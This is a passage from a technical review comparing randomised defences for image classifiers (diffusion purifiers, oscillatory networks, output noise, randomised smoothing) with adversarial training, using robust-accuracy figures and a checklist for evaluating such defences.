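| Original paper | | 70.64 or 71.29 |
| Lee and Kim | Gradients through a shortened purifier; PGD with EOT in place of AutoAttack | 46.84 |
| Li and colleagues | Gradients through the whole purifier | 45.83 |
| Group cited by Liu and Wei | Attacker knows the draws | 16.8 |

Computing a gradient normally requires storing every intermediate result, and a hundred denoising steps produce more than the computer's memory can hold. The original test avoided this problem with the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second differential equation. The method is exact in theory, but the numerical solver makes errors, and an attack that follows the wrong gradient misses adversarial examples.

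Lee and Kim used a shorter purifier for the attack. It removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger denoising steps, so the computer can store the result of each step and backpropagate through them directly. The resulting gradient is only approximate, but it made the attack much stronger. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the shortened purifier. Adjoint gradients were also misleading for SODEF, another defence they tested. With adjoint gradients, SODEF appeared to raise its underlying classifier's robust accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76%, but with full gradients the figure was 49.28%, lower than without SODEF.

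The choice of attack mattered too. With gradients from the shortened purifier, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under PGD with EOT. At the L2 budget of 0.5, the difference was only about two points (81.70% against 79.45%). One possible reason AutoAttack was weaker is that APGD keeps the best image found so far and adjusts its step size according to whether the loss has risen. When the loss is random, an image can look best because of a single lucky draw.

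Many earlier tests of purification used an attack called BPDA, in which the attacker runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient from a differentiable approximation (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025, *Keep It Real*). The simplest approximation assumes the purifier leaves the image unchanged. That assumption gives a poor substitute for the true gradient of a diffusion model. Lee and Kim measured a robust accuracy of 81.45% for DiffPure under BPDA. GDMP, the variant that steers denoising towards the input, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under their own attack. DISCO, a purifier that does not use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero. The three PurSAMERE settings used earlier to illustrate a trade-off curve were also tested with approximate gradients, so their robust accuracies may be far too high.

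Li and colleagues computed the gradient through all the denoising steps by checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recalculates the others when needed. This takes longer but introduces no approximation. They ran PGD three times on 512 images, using 200 steps with 20 draws per step. DiffPure's average robust accuracy was 45.83%. With 40 draws per step it was 45.64%, and with 400 steps it was 46.16%. Both changes are smaller than the standard deviation between runs, about 1.3 points, so a longer attack of the same kind would probably not lower the accuracy much further.

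The figures of 46.84% and 45.83% are close partly by coincidence. Li and colleagues list 51.13% for Lee and Kim's attack, so the two papers' headline figures probably come from different classifiers or settings. By that figure, exact gradients lowered robust accuracy by about five points. Either way, DiffPure's robust accuracy against an attacker who cannot predict the draws is at most about 46%, with a sampling margin of ±4.3 points for 512 images.

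The earlier revisions came from stronger attacks on the same quantity, $A_{\text{fresh}}$, but the fall to 16.8% comes from measuring a different quantity, $A_{\text{known}}$. The lower figure doesn't mean that the 46% was wrong.

### What survives when the draws are fixed

Liu and Wei connect these two quantities by splitting measured robustness into two parts:

$$\text{Robust}[f] = \text{Robust}[f_{\xi_{\text{test}}}] + \text{Residual}[\xi_{\text{test}}, \xi_{\text{attack}}].$$

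The first part is the accuracy when the attack and the final prediction use the same draws, $\xi_{\text{test}}$. The residual is the accuracy the defence gains because the attacker used other draws, $\xi_{\text{attack}}$, and so perturbed the input in the wrong direction.

Liu and Wei measured both on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a purifier that uses 100 noise steps. With fresh draws, accuracy was 71.9% under ordinary PGD and 59.3% under PGD with EOT. With the draws fixed, accuracy was 23.7%. The residual was therefore 48.2 points for ordinary PGD and 35.6 points for PGD with EOT. Clean accuracy was about 86% in both conditions, so fixing the draws did not damage the purifier.

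Liu and Wei also made adversarial images for one fixed set of draws and tested them on another. Accuracy was 77.4%, higher than under ordinary PGD, which uses new draws at every step. Perturbations made for two different sets of draws had an average correlation of only 0.08. EOT perturbations did somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.17 to the perturbation for the draws used in the test. They conclude that EOT is a transfer attack, because it finds a change that works against the average of many purifiers, and the tester then applies that change to one particular purifier.

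Averaging over more draws cannot close this gap completely. If the directions for any two draws have correlation $\rho$, the average of a very large number of them has correlation $\sqrt{\rho}$ with the direction for a new draw, which is about 0.29 for $\rho = 0.08$. PGD perturbations don't average as neatly as this calculation assumes, but it suggests that even unlimited averaging would leave the attacker far from the best direction for a given draw.

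Liu and Wei propose that direction matters so much because the harmful directions around an image form a narrow cap on a sphere. A change fools the network only if it points far enough towards the centre of the cap. They tested this on 1,000 images using an ordinary classifier without a purifier. For each image, they mixed a random direction with the adversarial one and gradually increased the weight on the adversarial direction, keeping the length of the change constant. Accuracy typically fell from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the range of weights, which is the kind of sharp drop the cap model predicts.

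For the purifier itself, the residual shrank as the correlation with the fixed-draw attack grew, but there were no data for correlations between about 0.2 and 1. Every attack that used unknown draws had a correlation below about 0.2, and the only other point was the fixed-draw attack itself, where the correlation is 1 and the residual is 0 by definition.

The robustness that remains with fixed draws comes from compression, meaning that the purifier removes most of the differences between similar images. Liu and Wei took slightly altered versions of an image, all within an L2 radius of about 1.0, and purified them with the same draws. The purified images lay within 0.24 of their centre. When the draws varied as well, the radius grew to 3.28. Purification also moved attacked images further from the clean original, increasing the L2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. This contradicts the usual explanation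 that purification restores the original image.

Accuracy under the fixed-draw attack was higher when compression was stronger. In the table, a ratio of 0.231 means purification shrinks a small random difference to 23.1% of its size. Unlike DDIM, DDPM adds fresh noise during denoising.

| Noise steps | DDPM, ratio | DDPM, accuracy (%) | DDIM, ratio | DDIM, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1 | 0.641 | 0.1 |
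| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6 | 0.364 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7 | 0.281 | 10.9 |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3 | 0.241 | 15.6 |

DDPM is still more robust than DDIM when the attacker knows all the noise, so the fresh noise does more than make the defence unpredictable. When the attacker did not know the noise, Li and colleagues found a smaller difference at 100 steps, with robust accuracy of 45.83% for DDPM and 41.21% for DDIM. DDIM had the higher clean accuracy in that test, at 93.50% against 90.49%.

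### Whether hidden draws count as robustness

Liu and Wei call the robustness that remains with fixed draws the defence's real robustness. They attribute the rest to gradient masking, where the attack fails because it cannot find a good direction. Better attacks have repeatedly broken earlier defences that relied on hiding useful gradients from the attacker, which supports their view. Fixing the draws also removes any doubt about whether the tester averaged over enough of them, and shows how much robustness would remain if the random numbers leaked.

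The opposing view is that unpredictability is the defence. This fits Carlini and colleagues' rule that a defence may keep secret the random numbers it draws afresh for each prediction. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) take this view in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* and try to maximise the randomness. They varied the share of new noise at each denoising step from zero, which is DDIM, to one. Robust accuracy under PGD with EOT rose continuously with that share. However, it would also rise if the extra randomness only made PGD less efficient, so we can't tell from this experiment which view is right.

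The disagreement is about how much of the residual a better attack could remove without knowing the draws. It could clearly remove some, since Liu and Wei's EOT attack left 59.3%, while Li and colleagues' attack on a similar purifier left about 46%. If Li and colleagues' attack is close to the strongest possible, roughly 22 points of protection remain above the 23.7% for fixed draws, though the two purifiers had different clean accuracies, so this estimate is imprecise. Their result did not change when they doubled the draws or the steps, which suggests that much of this protection is real against an attacker who doesn't know the draws. But PGD can also stop improving because it is stuck, and no one has proved that no stronger attack exists.

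If a deployment draws new random numbers each time and keeps them private, $A_{\text{fresh}}$ under the strongest available attack is therefore the right figure to match against adversarial training. $A_{\text{known}}$ is also useful because it shows how much the defender would lose if an attacker learned those numbers.

### Oscillatory Predictive Learning

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports 76.63% robust accuracy for OPL under AutoAttack-rand with 20 draws, an average over five trained networks. If this figure held up, OPL would be more robust than any of the adversarially trained networks described earlier. The paper also reports several further attacks at 8/255, and these allow a partial check:

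| Attack | OPL (%) | Without predictive pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.81 | 84.99 |
| AutoAttack-rand, 20 draws | 76.63 | 64.98 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 draws | 76.10 | |
| Square Attack | 81.81 | |
| Images transferred from a ResNet-50 | 70.59 | 67.05 |

The PGD results fell from 79.80% at 10 steps to 77.90% at 20, 76.51% at 50 and 76.10% at 100. We would expect this from a working attack that has nearly levelled off. Square Attack was weaker than the gradient attacks, which is also normal.

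The transferred images were made on an ordinary ResNet-50 without using OPL, yet they fooled OPL more often than the attacks that had full access to it. A white-box attacker could submit the same images, so OPL's robust accuracy is at most about 70.6%. The paper acknowledges that 76.63% is not a worst case and that stronger attacks may lower it further.

Using the more damaging attack for each image would probably lower the accuracy further. AutoAttack-rand removes about 10.2 points from the clean accuracy, and the transferred images remove 16.2. If the two attacks fooled completely different images, only about 60% would survive both. The combined figure is therefore between 60% and 71%, and the tester could find it by combining results the experiments have already produced.

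Predictive pretraining appears to add 11.65 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack-rand, a white-box attack, but it adds only 3.54 against transferred images. The white-box attack should be the stronger of the two, and it is without pretraining, but it becomes the weaker once the network is pretrained. Pretraining may therefore have made OPL's gradients less useful to an attacker as well as making the network more robust.

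The version of OPL with a fixed starting state, which scored 76.81%, would be easier to test thoroughly because it is deterministic. Testing it requires no averaging and can use all four attacks in the standard AutoAttack.

OPL's claimed lead of 5.34 points is over DiffPure's original 71.29%, which later evaluations have superseded. Using 45.83% instead would widen the lead to about 31 points, but this would be unfair to DiffPure, because the lower figure comes from a 200-step attack with exact gradients and nobody has reported an equally demanding test of OPL. A fair comparison would run the same attacks on both.

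### The claim for output randomisation

Park and colleagues claimed in 2021 to beat adversarial training on clean and robust accuracy together. Their white-box defence adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100 to the network's raw class scores during training, and none at prediction time. The finished network is therefore deterministic, and the usual worries about random draws don't apply to it. They attacked each network with ten PGD steps, using either cross-entropy or the Carlini-Wagner loss, which compares the correct class with the most probable wrong one. These are the results for a wide ResNet:

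| Training | Clean (%) | PGD, cross-entropy (%) | PGD, Carlini-Wagner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.32 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 86.30 | 47.95 | 48.61 |
| Output noise | 94.38 | 88.07 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial and output noise | 88.92 | 82.03 | 42.09 |

Output noise is 8.08 points more accurate than adversarial training on clean images and 40.12 points more accurate under the cross-entropy attack. (The paper's text gives the gains as 12.08 and 41.92 points, which do not match its table.) Changing the attack's loss reduces the robust accuracy of output noise to zero.

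Park and colleagues think the cross-entropy attack gets stuck at a local maximum. Their training method suggests a related cause. To withstand such large noise, a network has to score the correct class far above the others, and this kind of extreme confidence flattens the cross-entropy gradient in the failures that Croce and Hein described.

Combining output noise with adversarial training gives 2.62 points more clean accuracy than adversarial training alone. But accuracy under the more damaging loss is 42.09%, which is 5.86 points below the 47.95% for adversarial training alone. A lighter form of adversarial training might gain as much clean accuracy for the same drop in robustness, so the experiment does not show that output noise gives a better trade-off. The paper gives the attacker's budget as 0.8 and the step size as 2. A step larger than the whole budget makes little sense, so 0.8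 is probably a misprint for 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

### A checklist

Before using the robust accuracy of a randomised defence in a matched comparison, a reader can check the following.

- Did the attack use the gradient of the whole defence? Checkpointing makes this possible when memory is short, and a shortened purifier is the next best choice. Results that rest only on BPDA or the adjoint method are provisional.
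- Did the testers raise the number of draws and the number of steps separately until accuracy stopped falling? The test by Li and colleagues, which doubled each in turn, is a good model. A single setting such as 20 draws cannot show whether 40 would have found more.
- Did they try more than one loss? Output randomisation passed with one and failed completely with another.
- Did they add transferred images and a query-only attack such as Square Attack? If either lowers accuracy below the white-box result, the white-box attack has missed something. The final figure should count the most damaging attack on each image.
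- Did they design an attack for this particular defence? Räber and colleagues point out that Lee and Kim tested their own improved purifier only with the attack that had defeated DiffPure, and that defences without a tailored test have often turned out weaker than reported.
- How many images did they use, and what does the stated error cover? Repeated runs on the same 512 images show the variation due to random draws but not the larger uncertainty due to the choice of images.
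- Does the figure refer to one fresh draw, a vote over a stated number of draws, or draws that the attacker knows? Clean accuracy has to follow the same rule. The testers should also score the finished adversarial images on new draws, because reusing the ones that guided the attack mixes up the first and last of these cases.

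## Comparing the two at equal robustness under white-box attack

The figures for adversarial training are more reliable than those for randomised defences. Wang and colleagues' network has 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy, and Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network has 93.68% and 73.71%. Both robust accuracies were measured against all four attacks in AutoAttack at 8/255 in L-infinity. The fairest figure to compare with these for a randomised defence is the lowest robust accuracy that any published attack on it has produced.

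### Oscillatory Predictive Learning

OPL has 86.81% clean accuracy, and adversarial images transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 lower its robust accuracy to 70.59%. Wang and colleagues' network is almost exactly as robust, and its clean accuracy is 6.44 points higher. The matched gap is 6.87 points, because $A_D(r)$ is the highest clean accuracy among models with robust accuracy of at least $r$, and the network with 93.68% clean accuracy also meets that threshold.

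No adversarially trained network matches OPL's headline robust accuracy of 76.63%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* lists that figure in the same table as the 73.71% network and MeanSparse, at 75.28%, but warns that the attacks differed. On the transferred images, however, OPL's robust accuracy is lower than that of both.

Stronger attacks on OPL could only widen the gap. Let $a$ be its clean accuracy, $\hat r$ its measured robust accuracy and $r$ its true robust accuracy, which cannot be higher than $\hat r$. Write $A_{\text{AT}}$ for the curve of adversarial training. This curve never rises as the required robustness increases, so

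$$A_{\text{AT}}(r) - a \;\ge\; A_{\text{AT}}(\hat r) - a.$$

A better attack would lower OPL's measured robustness but leave its clean accuracy at 86.81%. An adversarially trained model would then need less robustness to match OPL, and less robust models can usually have higher clean accuracy. For example, if OPL's true robustness were 65%, MixedNUTS would match it with 95.19% clean accuracy. The gap would then be 8.38 points, provided that blends of a robust and a standard network count as adversarial training.

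The argument assumes that the figures for adversarial training are about right. If AutoAttack also overestimated the robustness of those networks, the gap could shrink, or none of them might match OPL's robust accuracy. The 93.68% network is 3.12 points above OPL in robust accuracy, while Wang and colleagues' network is only 0.10 points above. Both are plain WideResNets with no random step or unusual layer that could make gradients unreliable, so a large error is less likely for them than for OPL.

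Better tuning of OPL could also shrink the gap. One run in the paper's parameter sweep reached 87.91% clean accuracy and 75.85% under AutoAttack-rand. If that run's accuracy on transferred images stayed above 70%, the gap would be 5.77 points. The 6.87-point minimum therefore applies only to the published model.

### DiffPure and sample-specific noise

Adversarial training beats DiffPure on both clean and robust accuracy, so there is no need to compare them at equal robustness. Li and colleagues measured 90.49% clean accuracy for DiffPure and 45.83% robust accuracy under their attack with exact gradients. Sun and colleagues measured 89.71% clean and 47.98% robust accuracy, using PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step on 512 images. The adversarially trained network with 93.68% clean accuracy is three to four points better on clean images and 26 to 28 points better under attack.

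Some of that lead comes from the network's size, but much of it remains with a smaller network. Sun and colleagues used a WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier. Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture adversarially on a million generated images and reached 92.46% clean and 62.32% robust accuracy, 2.75 and 14.34 points higher than DiffPure.

Sun and colleagues tried two other white-box attacks on DiffPure, and neither would change this comparison much. DiffPure's accuracy was 47.16% under DiffAttack, slightly lower than under PGD, and 54.95% under Diff-PGD. Under AutoAttack-rand it was 66.73%, which on its own would make DiffPure look more robust than the network with 62.32% robust accuracy.

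Adversarially trained networks no longer lead on both clean and robust accuracy once the amount of noise used in purification depends on the image. With Sun and colleagues' rule for setting the noise and a WideResNet-70-16 classifier, DiffPure has 94.47% clean and 52.47% robust accuracy, and GDMP has 95.57% and 46.03%. Both are more accurate on clean images than any adversarially trained network in this comparison except the MixedNUTS blend, but they are far less robust. Comparing the two families therefore requires matching their robustness, and more recent purifiers cover the range between 50% and 63% robust accuracy.

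### Tables that list both families

The two families often appear side by side in papers that propose a new purifier. Two such papers from 2025 share some authors, an experimental set-up and most of their baseline rows. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei and colleagues) varies the noise within each image, while *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues) proposes a purifier called FreqPure.

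FreqPure relies on the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests lie. Low frequencies carry the broad shapes and high frequencies the fine detail. Attacks mostly damage the high frequencies, whereas the noise in diffusion purification damages all of them. At every denoising step, FreqPure therefore puts the low-frequency amplitudes of the incoming image back into the diffusion model's current estimate:

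$$\hat A = H A_{\text{input}} + (1-H) A_{\text{estimate}}.$$

The filter $H$ is 1 below a chosen cutoff frequency and 0 above it. Attacks disturb the phases even at low frequencies, so copying the input's low-frequency phases would preserve part of the attack. FreqPure instead keeps the purified image's low-frequency phases within a fixed distance of the input's.

These are some of the rows for a WideResNet-28-10 classifier at 8/255. GNS is Lee and Kim's purifier, and the contrastive method steers the denoising with an extra loss.

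| Defence | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 88.54 | 65.93 | 63.38 |
| Adversarial training, Gowal and colleagues, 2020, extra images | 87.51 | 66.01 | 62.76 |
| DiffPure | 90.07 | 56.84 | 63.60 |
| GNS | 90.16 | 55.82 | 70.47 |
| Contrastive guidance | 91.41 | 49.22 | 77.08 |
| FreqPure | 92.19 | 59.39 | 77.35 |
| *Divide and Conquer* | 93.16 | 59.38 | 80.45 |

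The two columns for robust accuracy give opposite rankings. Under AutoAttack the best purifier is 17 points ahead of the best adversarially trained network, but under PGD it is almost seven points behind. The AutoAttack column also mixes two tests, the standard version for adversarially trained networks and the "rand" version for purifiers. The "rand" version is weak against diffusion purifiers. PGD ran for 200 steps with 20 draws per step and took its gradients from a shortened purifier. The test of the contrastive method used only half as many steps, so the 49.22% result overstates its robustness.

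The lower figure in each row gives a fairer comparison. On that figure, adversarial training has higher robust accuracy, at 63.38% against about 59.4% for the two new purifiers, but the purifiers have 3.7 and 4.6 points more clean accuracy.

The rows also come from different numbers of test images. The purifiers were tested on 512 images, and their accuracies fit that number (93.16% is 477 out of 512). The adversarially trained network's 63.38% cannot come from 512 images, because the nearest possible values are 63.28% and 63.48%. It equals the published figure for the same network on the full test set. If the 512-image subset is as easy as the one in DiffPure's original test, the tables put adversarial training at a disadvantage of about 1.3 points.

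The tables' figure of 56.84% for DiffPure under PGD is probably a misprint. It is exactly ten points higher than Lee and Kim's 46.84%, although DiffPure's AutoAttack and L2 results match theirs. *Divide and Conquer* also claims a lead of 3.56 points under PGD, which is its margin over GNS at 55.82%. GNS would be the runner-up only if DiffPure's figure were below that.

Both papers mark the networks that used extra data, but neither counts generated images as extra data. The first row is unmarked, although Gowal and colleagues trained that network with 100 million images from a diffusion model. The adversarially trained networks in these tables also date from 2020 to 2022. The tables omit Wang and colleagues' networks, which had been public for two years and would have changed the ranking for the larger classifier. At that size, Wang and colleagues' network has 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust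 accuracy, compared with 92.22% and 66.56% for the best adversarially trained network in the tables.

### The gap at different levels of robustness

Each row of the table below compares the clean accuracy of one randomised defence with 93.68%, the highest for a single adversarially trained network that is at least as robust. A positive gap means the adversarially trained network has higher clean accuracy. All five purifiers use a WideResNet-70-16 classifier and were the most accurate randomised defences found at their level of robustness. Their robust accuracies were measured using PGD with EOT.

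| Robust accuracy (%) | Randomised defence | Clean (%) | Matched gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.03 | GDMP, sample-specific noise | 95.57 | −1.89 |
| 52.47 | DiffPure, sample-specific noise | 94.47 | −0.79 |
| 57.03 | GNS, sample-specific noise | 93.82 | −0.14 |
| 59.79 | *Divide and Conquer* | 93.36 | +0.32 |
| 62.50 | FreqPure | 92.52 | +1.16 |
| 70.59 | OPL | 86.81 | +6.87 |

Adversarial training has a clear lead at 70% robustness, but the two families are close below about 60%. The purifiers' clean accuracies were measured on 512 images, so each has a sampling margin of about two points, and none of the first five gaps is larger than that.

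The easiest errors to identify all put adversarial training at a disadvantage. Its clean accuracy is listed as 93.68% in every row, although a network tuned for 50% robust accuracy would probably have a higher clean accuracy. If the comparison used MixedNUTS instead (95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy), purification would be ahead only in the first row, by 0.38 points.

The purifiers' robust accuracies are also likely to fall. The attacks on them used gradients from a shortened purifier, and exact gradients lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy by about another five points. A similar drop for every purifier would lower the level at which the two families break even from about 58% to about 53%. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that computing gradients quickly and accurately is still difficult for their purifier and earlier ones, and that this hampers evaluation.

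A random choice between two networks is itself a randomised defence, but it is a useful baseline here. This mixture uses the 93.68% network most of the time and otherwise an undefended WideResNet-28-10 with 96.0% clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 94.55% when the probabilities are set to guarantee 46.03% robust accuracy, and 94.35% when they are set to guarantee 52.47%. GDMP and DiffPure with sample-specific noise exceed the mixture's clean accuracy by 1.0 and 0.1 points, respectively. The other three purifiers have lower clean accuracy than the mixture at their own levels of robust accuracy, even though the mixture needs only one pass through one classifier per prediction.

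This comparison assumes that the attacker cannot predict the random draws. If the attacker could, the robustness of a purifier like DiffPure might fall to the 23.7% that Liu and Wei measured, while the figures for the adversarially trained networks would stay the same.

### Counting the training data

Requiring the training data to match changes the comparison, and how it changes depends on what counts as data. OPL trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, while Wang and colleagues' best network also trained on 50 million generated images.

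Without generated images, adversarial training does much worse. The most robust such network described earlier is Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 from 2020, with 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy. OPL has 1.52 points more clean accuracy and up to 13.45 points more robust accuracy, which reverses the ranking. Better networks trained on the 50,000 images may have appeared since 2020, but they would have to improve on both figures to match OPL.

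The reversal depends on OPL's robustness. OPL's accuracy under AutoAttack-rand and the transferred images combined could be as low as 60.4%, which would still put it 3.3 points ahead. To end its lead under attack, a new attack would have to lower its accuracy from 70.59% to below 57.14%, a drop of more than 13 points. Better attacks lowered DiffPure's measured robust accuracy by more than that, about 25 points. The reversal also depends on predictive pretraining. Without it, the oscillator network has 84.99% clean accuracy, slightly less than Gowal and colleagues' network, and at most 64.98% robust accuracy.

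The alternative is to count only real photographs. EDM, which generated Wang and colleagues' images, was trained only on CIFAR-10, so their network ultimately relies on the same 50,000 photographs as OPL. By this count, adversarial training still leads OPL by 6.44 points with equal data.

Adversarial training and purification are also on nearly equal terms when compared by the number of photographs they use. FreqPure and *Divide and Conquer* both purify images with a version of EDM trained on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training uses the diffusion model to generate training images, while purification uses it to clean test images. The next table compares the two approaches with the same classifier architecture.

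| Classifier | Use of EDM | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial training, 1 million images | 92.46 | 62.32 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | *Divide and Conquer* | 93.16 | 59.38 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | FreqPure | 92.19 | 59.39 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Adversarial training, 50 million images | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | *Divide and Conquer* | 93.36 | 59.79 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | FreqPure | 92.52 | 62.50 |

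With the smaller classifier, the three defences are within a point of each other on clean images and within about three points under attack, which is less than the sampling margin for 512 images. With the larger one, their clean accuracies are still close, but adversarial training is 8 to 11 points more robust. Adversarial training benefits much more from the larger network, helped by more images and longer training. A purifier's classifier was already accurate on clean images, and making it bigger does little to counter the adversarial changes that survive purification.

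The purifiers' version of EDM differed in that it never used the class labels. Generating images without labels lowered the clean accuracy of Wang and colleagues' smaller network by more than a percentage point, enough to cancel its small advantage over FreqPure. But there is little reason to withhold the labels, since they come with the 50,000 photographs and the purifiers' classifiers also use them.

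### Counting the computation

Most of the extra computation in adversarial training happens before the network is used. Each of the ten PGD steps takes one forward and one backward pass, and the parameter update takes another of each, so adversarial training requires about eleven times as many passes as ordinary training on the same images.

The largest runs far exceed that. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* puts the 73.71% network at $1.43 \times 10^{21}$ arithmetic operations and OPL at $3.99 \times 10^{18}$, on a single graphics card. The attack steps explain a factor of only about 11 in this 358-fold difference, and the larger network and far greater number of images explain the remaining factor of about 33. The paper, however, attributes the full difference to the absence of adversarial examples in OPL's training.

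Smaller adversarially trained networks come much closer to OPL's budget. Take Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10, which trained for 400 epochs of 50,000 images, or 20 million images in all. One forward pass of this architecture takes about $10^{10}$ operations, and a forward and a backward pass together take about three times that. With eleven such passes per image, training needs roughly

$$2 \times 10^{7} \times 11 \times 3 \times 10^{10} \approx 7 \times 10^{18}$$

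operations, less than twice OPL's total. This rough estimate leaves out the diffusion model, and training it and generating a million images could add a great deal.

At this smaller scale the result depends on whether the network may use generated images:

| Defence | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OPL | 86.81 | 60.4 to 70.59 |
| Adversarial training, 1 million generated images | 92.46 | 62.32 |
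| Adversarial training, no generated images | 82.59 | 54.37 |

Near the bottom of OPL's range, adversarial training with generated images would be ahead on both measures, with 5.65 points more clean accuracy. Near the top, it would have more clean accuracy but up to eight points less robustness, and none of Wang and colleagues' networks of this size could match OPL. The network without generated images is well behind OPL in either case. (Its clean accuracy comes from the end of training and its robust accuracy from an earlier, better point, so no single version of it need have had both.)

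Purification requires no attacks during training, but it slows every prediction. On one A100 graphics card, Sun and colleagues measured 3.9 seconds per image for DiffPure, 5.2 for GDMP and 14.9 for GNS. At that speed, classifying the 10,000 test images one after another would take DiffPure about 11 hours and GNS about 41. Processing images in batches would take less time but wouldn't reduce the number of operations. *Divide and Conquer* calls the denoising network twice at each step instead of once. A majority vote multiplies the time by the number of draws, so with 101 draws DiffPure would need more than six minutes per image.

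Which family needs less computation in total depends on how many predictions the system makes. If one pass through the diffusion model takes about as many operations as one through WideResNet-28-10, DiffPure's 100 denoising steps take $10^{12}$ operations per image. After about 1.4 billion predictions, DiffPure would have used as much computation as it took to train the 73.71% network. For the smaller network in the table, the equivalent number is about seven million. A defender who classifies a few thousand images a day might never make 1.4 billion predictions, but a large photo service could exceed that number within days.

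OPL trains without attacks and makes each prediction in a single pass through three layers, with three updates per layer. If its robustness withstands stronger attacks, it is the strongest candidate among these defences for a user with limited computing power.

### Other budgets and datasets, and the question of cause

The ranking at an L2 budget of 0.5 differs from the ranking at 8/255 in L-infinity. These results are for a WideResNet-70-16. The adversarially trained networks from Rebuffi and colleagues were tested with AutoAttack, and the purifiers with PGD with EOT, which was the stronger attack on them where both were tried.

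| Defence, L2 budget of 0.5 | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, extra images | 95.74 | 82.32 |
| Adversarial training, no extra images | 92.41 | 80.42 |
| GDMP, sample-specific noise | 95.57 | 84.64 |
| DiffPure, sample-specific noise | 95.12 | 84.38 |
| *Divide and Conquer* | 93.36 | 87.70 |
| FreqPure | 92.52 | 87.89 |

At 82% robust accuracy, the families have nearly the same clean accuracy, and only the purifiers go above 84%. The purifiers were again tested less thoroughly, and the adversarially trained networks are from 2021, before the better generated images. OPL also does poorly under this budget. Its accuracy on transferred images is 78.52%, so the first network in the table is ahead of it on both measures.

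The tables use different adversarially trained networks for the two budgets, but *Divide and Conquer* and FreqPure have the same clean accuracy under both. An attacker who can choose between budgets would therefore be a harder test for adversarial training than the attacks in either table. Liu and Wei cite earlier findings that training against one attack usually reduces robustness to other kinds of change.

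On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, the best adversarially trained network in Pei and colleagues' table has 63.86% clean and 39.11% robust accuracy, while their own purifier has 74.51% and 60.06%. PGD ran for only 20 steps in this test, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10. Larger networks also change the comparison. The ten most robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's collection average 77.94% clean accuracy. Results for the same purifier also vary widely. DiffPure has 48.24% robust accuracy at one noise level in Pei and colleagues' table but 30.34% in Sun and colleagues' test.

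Comparing the defences at equal robustness also doesn't show why one has higher clean accuracy. OPL and Wang and colleagues' network differ in architecture, size, training images, training objective and use of randomness, and any of these could explain part of the 6.44-point gap. The OPL run with a fixed starting state suggests that randomness itself may contribute little. Ordinary training choices do affect clean accuracy. In an early experiment with the same type of pretraining, OPL had 84.35% clean and 76.56% robust accuracy, so later settings added about 2.5 points of clean accuracy at nearly the same robustness. Separating the causes would require training one OPL network with attacked images and one without, then testing each with a random and a fixed starting state.

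## Comparing guaranteed robustness: randomised smoothing

Every robust accuracy compared so far could fall if someone found a better attack. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because its robust accuracy comes from a proof. Its clean accuracy is lower than that of most defences described above, and its usual guarantee covers changes measured in L2.

### From votes to a radius

The defender makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and runs them through an ordinary network, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that the base classifier is most likely to give. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the image before this answer can change. If the most likely class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the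 answer stays the same for every change with an L2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.977)$ is about 2.

The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier except these probabilities, so the guarantee must hold for the worst classifier that fits them. With two classes, the worst classifier gives the correct answer on one side of a flat boundary and the wrong answer on the other, and the attacker moves the image straight towards that boundary. After a move of length $r$, the correct class has probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$. This is above one half when $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which agrees with the formula for $p_B = 1 - p_A$.

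Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. Their procedure classifies 100 noisy copies to pick a candidate class, then counts that class's votes among 100,000 new copies. It computes a lower bound on $p_A$ with 99.9% confidence from the count, and uses one minus that bound for $p_B$. If the lower bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. The chance of reporting too large a radius for an image is at most 0.1%.

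Suppose the image shows a ship, $\sigma$ is 0.25, and "ship" gets 98,000 of the 100,000 votes. The lower bound on $p_A$ is then about 0.9786, the upper bound on $p_B$ is 0.0214, and

$$R = \frac{0.25}{2}(2.026 + 2.026) \approx 0.51.$$

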